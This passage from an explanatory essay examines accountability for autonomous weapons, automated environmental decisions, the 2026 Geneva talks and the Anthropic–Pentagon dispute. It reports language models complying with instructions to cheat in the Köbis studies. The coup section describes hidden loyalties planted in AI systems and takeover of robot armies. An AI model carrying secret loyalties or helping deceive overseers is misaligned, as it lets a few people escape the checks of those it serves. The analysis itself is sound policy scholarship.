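The officer who sent the aircraft looks like a better candidate, since officers already answer for shells that land in the wrong place. But unlike a shell, the aircraft makes some choices itself. The more it chooses, the less its choices depend on the officer's orders, and Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for them.

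Sparrow argues that the aircraft cannot be held responsible either, because that would require being able to punish it, and nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. If the programmers, the officer and the aircraft cannot be held responsible for the deaths, nobody can, so he concludes that using the weapon is wrong. He compares using it to sending children into battle, because commanders cannot fully control child soldiers and the children are too young to bear the blame.

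The argument covers fewer weapons than the article's title suggests. Sparrow had in mind machines that act for reasons of their own. A Harpy attacks only radars that match a library people wrote, so its targets are easy to trace back to those people. The machines Sparrow described were imaginary in 2007, but software that plans its own steps has since made them a much less remote possibility.

### Answering for a risk

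The usual reply is that commanders answer for the risks they accept. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong object once in 200 attacks, and a commander orders 100 attacks. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 39 per cent. She cannot know which attack will go wrong, but she knows the risk and chose to take it. If she uses a weapon that nobody has tested, she is to blame for doing so. Filler takes this view in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, arguing that an army cannot lawfully or ethically use a system it does not reliably understand in the circumstances at hand.

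This deals with most of Sparrow's case. The remaining problem is a weapon that an army has tested properly and used for a good reason, but that still kills the wrong people. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, but the same thing happens when people make the decisions. The Pentagon punished nobody after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021. If justice requires a guilty person for every wrongful death, it rules out nearly every war ever fought. A commander can meet a weaker requirement, that someone must explain the decision and face the consequences. Simpson and Müller, who defended such weapons in 2016, concluded that the real question was whether they spread the risks of war fairly.

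Filler compares the commander to the captain of a warship. If the ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep in her cabin, the navy still removes her, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. The comparison supports removing a commander from her post but not imprisoning her, because the International Criminal Court can generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent and knowledge. A commander who accepted a 39 per cent chance of a wrongful attack may have been reckless, but she did not intend to kill civilians or know that she would. This leaves a legal gap, which governments could narrow by making reckless use of such weapons a crime. Filler also thinks that any gap results from institutions' choices and is not an inevitable effect of the technology.

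Filler also makes the same charge against commanders who refuse automated systems. A commander who rejects a more precise system because she is more comfortable with an older, less discriminating method may be accepting avoidable deaths to keep her conscience clear. This criticism is fair if the new system is more precise, but armies have seldom shown that.

### Liability without blame

Another reply is that someone can be liable without being at fault. International law already holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do. On that basis, Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm done by autonomous weapons, even if no individual committed a crime. Victims' families would not have to prove what anyone was thinking or work out how the software reached its decision.

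Sparrow could object that a treasury cannot feel responsible for anything, but the families might not mind if they were paid and learned what had happened. Collecting the money is a more serious problem, because courts in one country are usually reluctant to hear claims about another country's military operations. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, or about $250,000 each, without admitting legal liability. A Tomahawk missile costs roughly $2 million, so compensation at that rate for eight deaths would cost about as much as one missile. This would help the families a little, but it would give an army little financial reason to test its software more carefully.

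Responsibility can also fall on several people to different degrees. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Santoro points out that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. He would apply the same scale to the people who design, buy and approve a system. An engineer who ignored a known fault, or a procurement officer who skipped the checks, would then bear more responsibility than one who followed sound procedures.

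That seems right, but it can spread the blame among so many people that no one's share is large enough to matter. At Minab, for example, analysts, database staff, commanders and the defence secretary each made the error a little less likely to be discovered, though no autonomous weapon was involved. A workable system would name one person beforehand who must answer for the whole chain and has the power to stop it.

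### Cheating by machine

A person may be fully responsible for a machine's actions and still feel less responsible for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more money for higher reports, so they could profit by lying. Some participants reported the results themselves. Others had a program do it, which they instructed by writing an explicit rule for each number, choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, or setting its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

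About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they gave a machine explicit rules and no more than 16 per cent when they only set it a goal. Köbis and colleagues found a similar pattern when participants could choose whether to delegate. Someone who asks for more profit can leave the lie to the machine instead of writing a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". People may also choose a middle setting because it looks reasonable, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

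In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model. They did not always ask the model to cheat more than they asked the person. But when told to cheat to the full extent, the models were far more likely to comply, while many of the human agents refused even though refusing cost them money. Telling the models that cheating was forbidden in that particular task made them more honest but usually did not stop all cheating. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

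These results don't show that officers would kill more civilians if they used software. The participants were playing for small sums, nobody got hurt, and no court or superior officer would ever examine what they had done. Lying for one's own profit also differs from attacking an enemy on behalf of a country. But a vague goal probably provides cover in war too. A commander who tells a system to "maximise pressure on the enemy" has not ordered anything illegal, and may not want to know how it interprets the instruction.

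The results apply more directly to regulation, where people do lie for money. One of the studies used a game about reporting income for tax. A fishing company that asked its software to fill in catch reports and "protect our quota" would be much like the participants who set a goal. A regulator could reduce the temptation by requiring companies to state explicitly what the software must not do and to keep their instructions so that inspectors can read them.

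### The Dutch nitrogen calculator

Courts have dealt with automated decisions under environmental law. In the Netherlands, nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry settles on nature reserves, where it helps grasses and nettles crowd out rarer plants. Under a national programme that began in July 2015, a farmer who wanted a bigger barn entered the details into AERIUS, a government calculator, which estimated how much extra nitrogen would land on each protected site. In general, the farmer needed a permit if the result was above 1 mol per hectare per year, which is 14 grams of nitrogen. Between 0.05 and 1 mol, most farmers only had to notify the authorities, and below 0.05 mol they did not have to notify anyone.

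Small assumptions could therefore decide whether anyone looked at the case. Suppose the calculator uses an emission figure of 8 kilograms of ammonia per cow each year for a type of barn, and calculates a deposit of 0.9 mol. If the barn emits 11 kilograms per cow, the deposit is about 1.24 mol, and the farmer needs a permit. A neighbour who sees only the final figure cannot tell that the emission figure was too low.

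Environmental groups challenged several farm permits granted under the programme. On 17 May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that decisions based wholly or partly on such software could be a black box to citizens, who could not check how the authorities had reached the result and were therefore at a disadvantage in court. The judges required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations in full, in good time and without being asked. Publishing the software alone would not be enough, because people also need to know why its makers chose one emission figure over another.

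Disclosure made the calculations easier to dispute, but it didn't make them right. In 2019 the Council of State found that the programme could not serve as a basis for permits because it allowed new pollution in return for uncertain future improvements to nature. That fault lay in the policy, so even a perfect calculator would not have fixed it. In 2020 an expert committee led by the scientist Leen Hordijk concluded that AERIUS was unsuitable for individual permits because it gave more local detail than its accuracy could support. Even a fully documented result, given to two decimal places, could be a poor estimate for a particular patch of heath.

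### Automating impact assessment

Most governments require an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely harm, before they approve a mine or a motorway. Under Australia's main environmental law, developers must refer a project to the minister if it is likely to have a "significant impact" on protected places or species. The minister may approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. A review of the law criticised the process as slow, costly and inflexible, and considered automating the approval of low-risk projects.

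Nay, Huggins and Deane (2021), in *Automated Decision-Making and Environmental Impact Assessments*, argue against automating these decisions, even with a person reviewing the output. They think the vagueness of "significant" is useful because it lets the minister consider any kind of harm, including kinds that scientists did not understand when parliament passed the law, and forces somebody to think about how to weigh that harm against jobs. Fixed rules are poorly suited to such a standard. Software that learns from past cases can be hard to explain and may perpetuate assumptions that no longer hold. Nay and colleagues would instead use software to organise the data and predict the effects.

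They accept that discretion has drawbacks, since developers cannot be sure what the law requires of them and ministers may treat similar projects differently. Their argument is also much stronger for a coal mine than for a farm track. But automating only the low-risk cases is difficult, because someone has to decide which ones are low-risk. Suppose 40 projects in turn each clear 1 per cent of a rare parrot's remaining woodland. A program that examined them one at a time might approve them all, leaving the parrot with about two thirds of its woodland. Software that kept a running total would reveal the combined loss, and an official could then decide when to stop approving projects.

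A court may also find that a computer's output is not a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel most of the interest on his debt. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The taxpayer therefore could not hold the office to the letter. A parliament can prevent this by legislating that the output counts as the decision of a named official, who must then defend it.

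A neighbour who objects to a barn needs the assumptions behind the calculation in a form that she or her expert can understand, and a way to rerun it with a corrected figure. She also needs a court that can cancel the permit, preferably before the farmer builds. Dutch law came reasonably close to providing all this. People on a target list have none of these protections. They do not know they are on the list, and no court will hear them before the strike. The people who control the weapon have to provide the protection that a judge gives the neighbour, which is why diplomats have argued for so long about how much control the law should require.

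### Control, judgement and involvement

The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, though it does not mention them. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep attacks proportionate, and take feasible precautions. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, so a state cannot pass the duty to a machine. But the protocol doesn't specify how close to the attack their decision must be, so governments have proposed different standards.

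The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that such control requires predictable and reliable technology, and users who know what it does and where they are using it. People must also be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test in 2018. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. An officer who spends twenty seconds on each name would not meet either standard.

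The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, by pressing a button each time the weapon recommended a strike. This is a good objection to treating a button as a safeguard, but a less convincing objection to meaningful control, which most of its supporters understand as more than a button. The weakness of the American phrase is that the government that wants to use the weapon also decides what is "appropriate".

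Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" is weaker still as worded, since a person can be involved without controlling anything. Each standard could allow a Harpy over an empty stretch of sea, where a crew can be fairly sure that any radar belongs to an enemy ship. Over a city, meaningful control would probably require limits on where and how long the weapon could circle, and up-to-date knowledge of what was below it. The British and American phrases might require the same limits, or might require only that an officer consider the matter before launch.

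### The American directive

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. The current published version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgement, and realistic tests against enemies who adapt. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

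Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the setting requires a new review. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming missiles, such as the Phalanx gun, do not need these reviews if an operator supervises them.

The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire on them, so it appears to fall outside the directive, although such software now influences far more attacks than fully autonomous weapons do. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having rules, but called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about ethics and accountability.

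In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the text within 90 days and review it every year, according to The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. The deadline was 3 September. By late September the Pentagon had not released a new version, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating but not replacing. In a June letter about the directive, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

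The new text's effect will depend on whether people follow it, and officials have a mixed record of following the Pentagon's softer guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, of officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow a 2021 memo on responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the memo, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the figures can't be generalized to all 300. But they show that an official can be formally responsible for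 a system without knowing whether anyone will monitor it.

### Geneva, November 2026

An international rule would be harder for one government to rewrite. In 2023 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement, but did not decide whether it would be binding. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

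The group finished its text in September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day. According to The Washington Post's account, relayed by IANS, they removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets, as well as the words "predictable" and "reliable". The text also no longer refers to explainability and traceability, the ability to work out afterwards how a system chose its target. Filler warns that a record of the system's choice is not the same as accountability, since a person still has to answer for what it shows. But without that record, an investigator may never find out whom to ask. The final text still describes human control and judgement as necessary for obeying the law.

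The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda.

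Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of how the text changed on the last night of negotiations, though he works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. The majority first wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, then settled for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. By two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and under the new text states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

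The conference adopted this early on Saturday, 21 November. Anews reports that a group of experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal force, and that a binding protocol remains possible. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

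Most governments wanted more than this. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Accounts agree that Russia led the opposition and that the United States resisted binding rules, but differ on how to divide the blame. Løvold holds both countries responsible. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The same report is inconsistent about Europe, listing European and NATO states as open to a new protocol but also naming Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed binding law, together with Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

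Opponents of a treaty argued publicly that the existing law of war is enough. A commander who bombs civilians does break the same law whether he uses a drone swarm or artillery. But that law mostly prescribes results and precautions, and it leaves each army to decide how much human attention these require. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the rest. Neither ban follows clearly from the present rules, so a treaty would add something. The Los Angeles Times offers a less principled reason for the resistance, which is that Russia, the United States and other leading developers want fewer restrictions on building such weapons.

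Any state can still block the result in 2028, because the convention works by consensus. The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined that treaty. Russia and Ukraine have since fired cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

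## Who gains power when decisions are automated

A treaty or directive restrains a government only if somebody can make the government comply. Judges and legislators help to do this, as do soldiers and officials who refuse orders they think are illegal or wrong. Critics fear that automation will leave fewer people in a position to refuse.

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can impose or stop a decision. Automation can cause this by letting a ruler rule with the help of fewer people, by letting a system's designers decide in advance which results it can produce, or by making a government dependent on a supplier it cannot easily replace. These changes can benefit different people. A general who replaces infantry with drones may gain power over his army but lose some to the company that makes the drones.

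### Ruling with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how rulers could manage with fewer people. The report, published by Forethought, an institute that studies advanced AI, starts from the fact that even dictators need people to fly helicopters, guard prisoners and collect taxes. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or do the job badly. If machines did all this work and followed one person's orders, that person would no longer have to persuade anyone to do it.

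This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots follow his orders, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law but never specify which takes priority, so the robots obey some of his illegal orders.

Someone outside the chain of command could also gain control. The head of an AI company might have its systems secretly train their successors to serve him, and armies might then buy those successors. An official with sole access to the best hacking software might take over an army's robots, which would be easier if most of the robots ran similar code. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that hiding a secret loyalty in a major system would still be very difficult, but they expected it to become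 easier once AI did most of the development work.

A ruler could also gain power gradually. Governments often have legal powers that they barely use because they lack the staff. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full time to watch a population of 16 million. With software that reads messages and tracks phones, a small office could do much of that work and enforce minor laws only against the ruler's opponents.

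The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and its most extreme versions also assume robots that can do a soldier's job. No army has replaced its soldiers yet. But a partly automated army could still be dangerous, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene.

### Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a good test of whether refusal matters. Hardliners in the government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building, and a large crowd gathered to protect it. The plotters planned an assault for the second night and were counting on Alpha, a KGB commando unit, but its officers expected a massacre and declined to attack. Several army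 commanders also stalled. The assault never happened, and the coup collapsed the next day.

Robots that followed the plotters' orders would probably have attacked. The evidence is imperfect, because the officers mostly told their stories after the coup had failed, when having refused helped them, and because the plotters themselves had hesitated. Refusal was probably important in Moscow, but not the whole explanation.

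Soldiers often obey orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison, but his superiors had replaced him, and soldiers, including his former troops, killed at least several hundred people. Davidson and colleagues cite a milder American case from 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. The attorney general and his deputy both refused, and the attorney general resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still caused a public outcry that badly damaged Nixon, so a refusal can have an effect even when someone else obeys.

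Moscow and Beijing differed partly in how easily the leaders could find replacements. Suppose a ruler has five commanders, each with a 20 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. He succeeds about a third of the time if he needs all five, and almost always if he needs only one. If robots running identical software replace all five units, and that software has the same 20 per cent chance of refusing, the robots will all respond alike.

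| Chance that the ruler succeeds | He needs all five units | He needs any one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Five human commanders | 33% | 99.97% |
| Five units with identical software | 80% | 80% |

Giving every unit identical software would remove much of the protection in a case like Moscow. It would add some in a case like Beijing, because the ruler could not keep asking until he found a willing unit. Human commanders talk to one another, so one refusal can encourage more. Much of the protection also depends on who can change the software. A ruler cannot retrain five commanders overnight, but he might be able to order an engineer to remove the part of the software that refuses orders.

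### Software that refuses

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train military AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, so human soldiers would have to respond to any domestic uprising. They would also divide control of the weapons among many officers and fit an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

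Software might refuse illegal orders more reliably than soldiers do, because it has no career to lose and no family to threaten. However, it would have to recognise that an order was illegal, which can be hard during a coup. In Moscow the vice-president had declared himself acting president and announced a state of emergency, while Yeltsin issued decrees calling this unlawful. A machine trained to obey the law would have had to determine whose claim was valid. It would also be easier to deceive than a soldier. A tank crew in Moscow could open the hatch and talk to the crowd, whereas a robot might have only the information its operators gave it, such as a false report that terrorists had seized parliament.

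A flat ban on robots firing at citizens avoids most of these legal puzzles, and a ruler would still need human soldiers for a crackdown. The ban would have to cover more than shooting, though, because robots could cut off a parliament's electricity or surround the building without firing a shot.

### Drones for the weaker side

Cheap weapons can also help people resist a stronger power. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses vital to the defence of democracy. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he wrote the statement during a dispute about military AI. Ukraine could hardly have matched Russia's artillery, but it could build drones in large numbers. In Myanmar, rebels fighting the generals who took power in 2021 used small drones to help overrun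 many army posts in late 2023. The army then acquired more drones and jammers and recovered some ground, so the advantage may not last.

This is a strong reply to the view that automation always favours the powerful, but it does less to answer the worry about coups. The people outside the Moscow parliament were mostly unarmed. The soldiers' reluctance to kill them protected them, and a crowd with drones would have given the soldiers a reason to shoot. A small group of plotters could also get cheap drones just as easily.

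### Who defines the problem

Automation can shift power even when nobody uses force. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) applies the political theorist Steven Lukes's distinction between three "faces" of power.

- Decision-making power is the ability to make others comply. In reinforcement learning, it belongs to whoever chooses a reward that favours one group's interests and puts the resulting policy into effect.
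- Agenda-setting power is control over the context in which people decide. Here it means determining what kinds of reward and what kinds of simulated world anyone gets to choose from.
- World-making power is the ability to shape what people take for granted. It comes from listing the states and actions and writing the rules by which the simulated world changes, because people may then accept the result without realising that there were alternatives.

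In one fishery example, a program sets a yearly quota and observes only the size of the fish stock. The designers could instead have described the stock as part of a wider ecosystem, or let the program close particular areas at particular times. Each version would produce a different policy and, over the years, different conditions in the sea.

Some arithmetic shows how much this choice can hide. Under the growth formula from the discussion of discount rates, rx(1 − x/K), the largest sustainable catch is 0.25rK, which comes from keeping the stock at half its natural size, K. If puffins eat the same fish and need the stock to stay at 0.7K, the sustainable catch would be 0.21rK, or 16 per cent less. Many people might accept that loss to keep the puffins. But a program that observes only fish and is rewarded only for the catch cannot identify this trade-off, and a minister will not learn of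 it from the program's recommended quota.

In the climate example, a 2019 study by Strnad and colleagues, a program learns to keep a simplified planet within safe limits. Its inputs are the carbon in the air, economic output and the stock of renewable energy. Its options are a carbon tax, subsidies for renewables and the protection of nature, and its reward depends on how far the planet stays from the limits. A government using such a program would still make the final decision, but it would choose from a list that somebody else had written. A company with high emissions would gain a great deal if the list left out the carbon tax. The program also receives economic output as a single total, so a policy that closed the only factory in one town and opened another elsewhere would appear to cause no loss.

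Chapman and colleagues accept that powerful people already define environmental problems to suit themselves, but they think reinforcement learning adds to the problem because its output is an action. Ministers given a climate forecast must still think of their own responses, whereas a trained program recommends one and usually cannot explain it. Chapman and colleagues also point out that a developer whose program ruined a fishery might escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what it would learn.

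The argument rests on reasoning rather than observed harm because most of these systems were still proposals when it was made. The power company that kept its coal plants in every scenario did set the agenda, but it used an ordinary planning model without machine learning.

### Ecological sovereigns

Jason Rhys Parry argues in his Real Life essay that automated conservation could make programmers "de facto ecological sovereigns". Few programmers have that much freedom today. At Sturt National Park, for example, the parks service decided which laser setting the cat-poisoning Felixers could use, and the programmers had to work within that decision.

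But the manufacturer kept updating the devices' software during the trial. If a park approved a device once and then accepted every update unchecked, the manufacturer could change which animals the device killed, by accident or on purpose. The charge therefore applies to whoever can alter the code after approval, which is more often a company than an individual programmer. A park could keep control by repeating the trial without poison after each major update.

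Parry also sees an advantage in giving software authority over land. Criminals and companies threaten and sometimes kill people who defend forests, but they cannot intimidate a program. This protection works best when no single person can change the program's instructions, because otherwise an attacker could threaten whoever holds the password.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, went to court over who could decide what military software may do. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts did not cover mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems if the company refused.

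On 26 February Amodei refused. He argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with the technology. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore offer little protection. He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, writing that they might be critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving it.

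DW reported that the Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. If so, accepting an exception for that use would have changed little in practice, which suggests that the dispute was largely about who had the right to forbid a use. The Pentagon also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Amodei himself agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

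On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain under two laws. This allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The label normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different decisions.

In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. She found that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its "arrogance" (quoted in Fortune's *Judge*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not read this law as requiring a bad motive. The Pentagon's concern only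 had to be reasonable. The evidence for this concern was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

The majority also relied on the supplier's continuing influence over its product. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The judges still thought it significant that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic had already fixed the refusals the government complained about. The same reasoning about training and updates would apply to almost any company that sells AI to an army.

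Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December.

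After the appeals court's September ruling, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying on CNBC on 20 November that it was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves room for other uses. He also said that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Amodei described, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

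The dispute between Anthropic and the military is evidence about how much each depended on the other, as well as about a company's ability to refuse. The military kept using Claude in the war against Iran after the talks had collapsed, so it either could not or would not replace the model quickly. Anthropic could afford to lose a customer, since investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A small company that relied on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

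The ruling also weakens one of the safeguards in the Forethought report, which recommends that AI companies restrict military uses in their contracts and observes that a government cannot rewrite those terms by itself. But the Pentagon could exclude the company instead of rewriting its terms. Other suppliers will have noticed that a court counted a model's past refusals against its maker. The ruling does not prevent a company from selling a model that refuses only illegal orders, which would be compatible with "any lawful use". But an army worried about refusals in battle would have to trust that model to tell legal orders from illegal ones.

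Letting suppliers veto military uses of their systems would give a few unelected executives a say over national defence. Without that veto, the limits would depend on how officials interpret the law, often in secret, so neither outcome would spread power very widely. Congress could reduce both dangers by deciding which uses to forbid.

### Britain's 26 suppliers

A government can protect itself by buying from many companies. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence chose 26 companies for Asgard, the army's targeting programme, including the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing, older arms companies such as QinetiQ and Leonardo, and general businesses such as BT, Oracle and Deloitte. The arrangement is worth up to £900 million over four years, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD sets out 900m framework for AI decision tools*, but nobody outside the ministry knows how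 much each company will get.

The Ministry of Defence can reopen the list to new companies. Its procurement notice, *DDAI/010 Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework*, contrasts this with older arrangements that "locked" suppliers in or out for the full term. Reopening the list should make suppliers less able to dictate terms, because they know they have rivals.

The number of companies can exaggerate how much choice a government has. Suppose one of the 26 won half the money and the other 25 shared the rest equally. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Here that gives about 3.8, so the market would be about as concentrated as one with four equal suppliers. The companies might also build their products on the same few AI models. Davidson and colleagues warn about this in particular,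 because a hidden flaw or loyalty in one model could reach every weapon built on it, whichever company made the weapon.

*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticises the secrecy of Britain's military AI and its reliance on private contractors. The two problems make each other worse. If members of parliament cannot see how the work is divided, they cannot tell whether the army could manage without its largest supplier.

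### Who owns the view from space

Environmental agencies depend on suppliers too. The American government has given away its Landsat satellite images since 2008, and anyone can use them to measure how much forest a country has lost. But each Landsat pixel covers a square 30 metres across. The private company Planet Labs photographs nearly all the world's land every day at a resolution of about three metres, fine enough to show a new logging road within days. An agency that plans its patrols around those images will struggle to direct them if the price rises or the contract ends.

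Governments can also use commercial satellite images as leverage over one another. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images it had been providing through an American government service. As a result, Ukraine could see less of the battlefield.

Owning the software can matter as much as owning the images. Chapman and colleagues expect officials to come to rely on a company's platform to compare policies and gradually stop using other methods. The company then influences which policies officials examine, even though ministers still sign the decisions and the company has never lobbied anyone. Chapman and colleagues do not expect technology companies to go further and take over environmental policy.

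### Rules that bind the strong

Automation can also take power away from those who have the most. When governments negotiate a quota from scratch, a country with a big fleet and many scientists can argue harder than a country with two delegates. A published formula gives both the same answer, as the southern bluefin procedure does for the total catch. Software can also help outsiders monitor powerful actors. Since 2016 the non-profit Global Fishing Watch has used ships' radio signals to publish maps of fishing around the world, so a poor coastal state can see foreign boats that it lacks the ships to follow. But Google helped found the project, so it still relied on a large technology company.

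A formula spreads power only if the weaker parties can check it. They need the code and enough information to run it themselves, as the Dutch court demanded for the nitrogen calculator. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, the code alone is not much use, because repeating the training may cost more than a small country can pay. Chapman and colleagues therefore want developers to document the training and tuning as well, and to consult the people who depend on the resource while defining the problem. Even if the fishery program's code had been published, only people who already knew that puffins ate the fish could have noticed that the program omitted puffins.

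Control of the data can matter more than control of the code. The tuna formula relies on catch rates from Japanese boats. In a hypothetical case, the true index is 1.45 but the reported one is 10 per cent too high. With the other data neutral and a current limit of 20,647 tonnes, the formula would add about 2,290 tonnes instead of 390. Japan would receive just over a third of the extra 1,900 tonnes, and the other members would share the rest, which would give them little immediate reason to complain. The genetic data are a valuable check because they do not depend on any one fleet's catch rates, so cutting the gene-tagging budget would give more influence to whoever supplies the remaining data.

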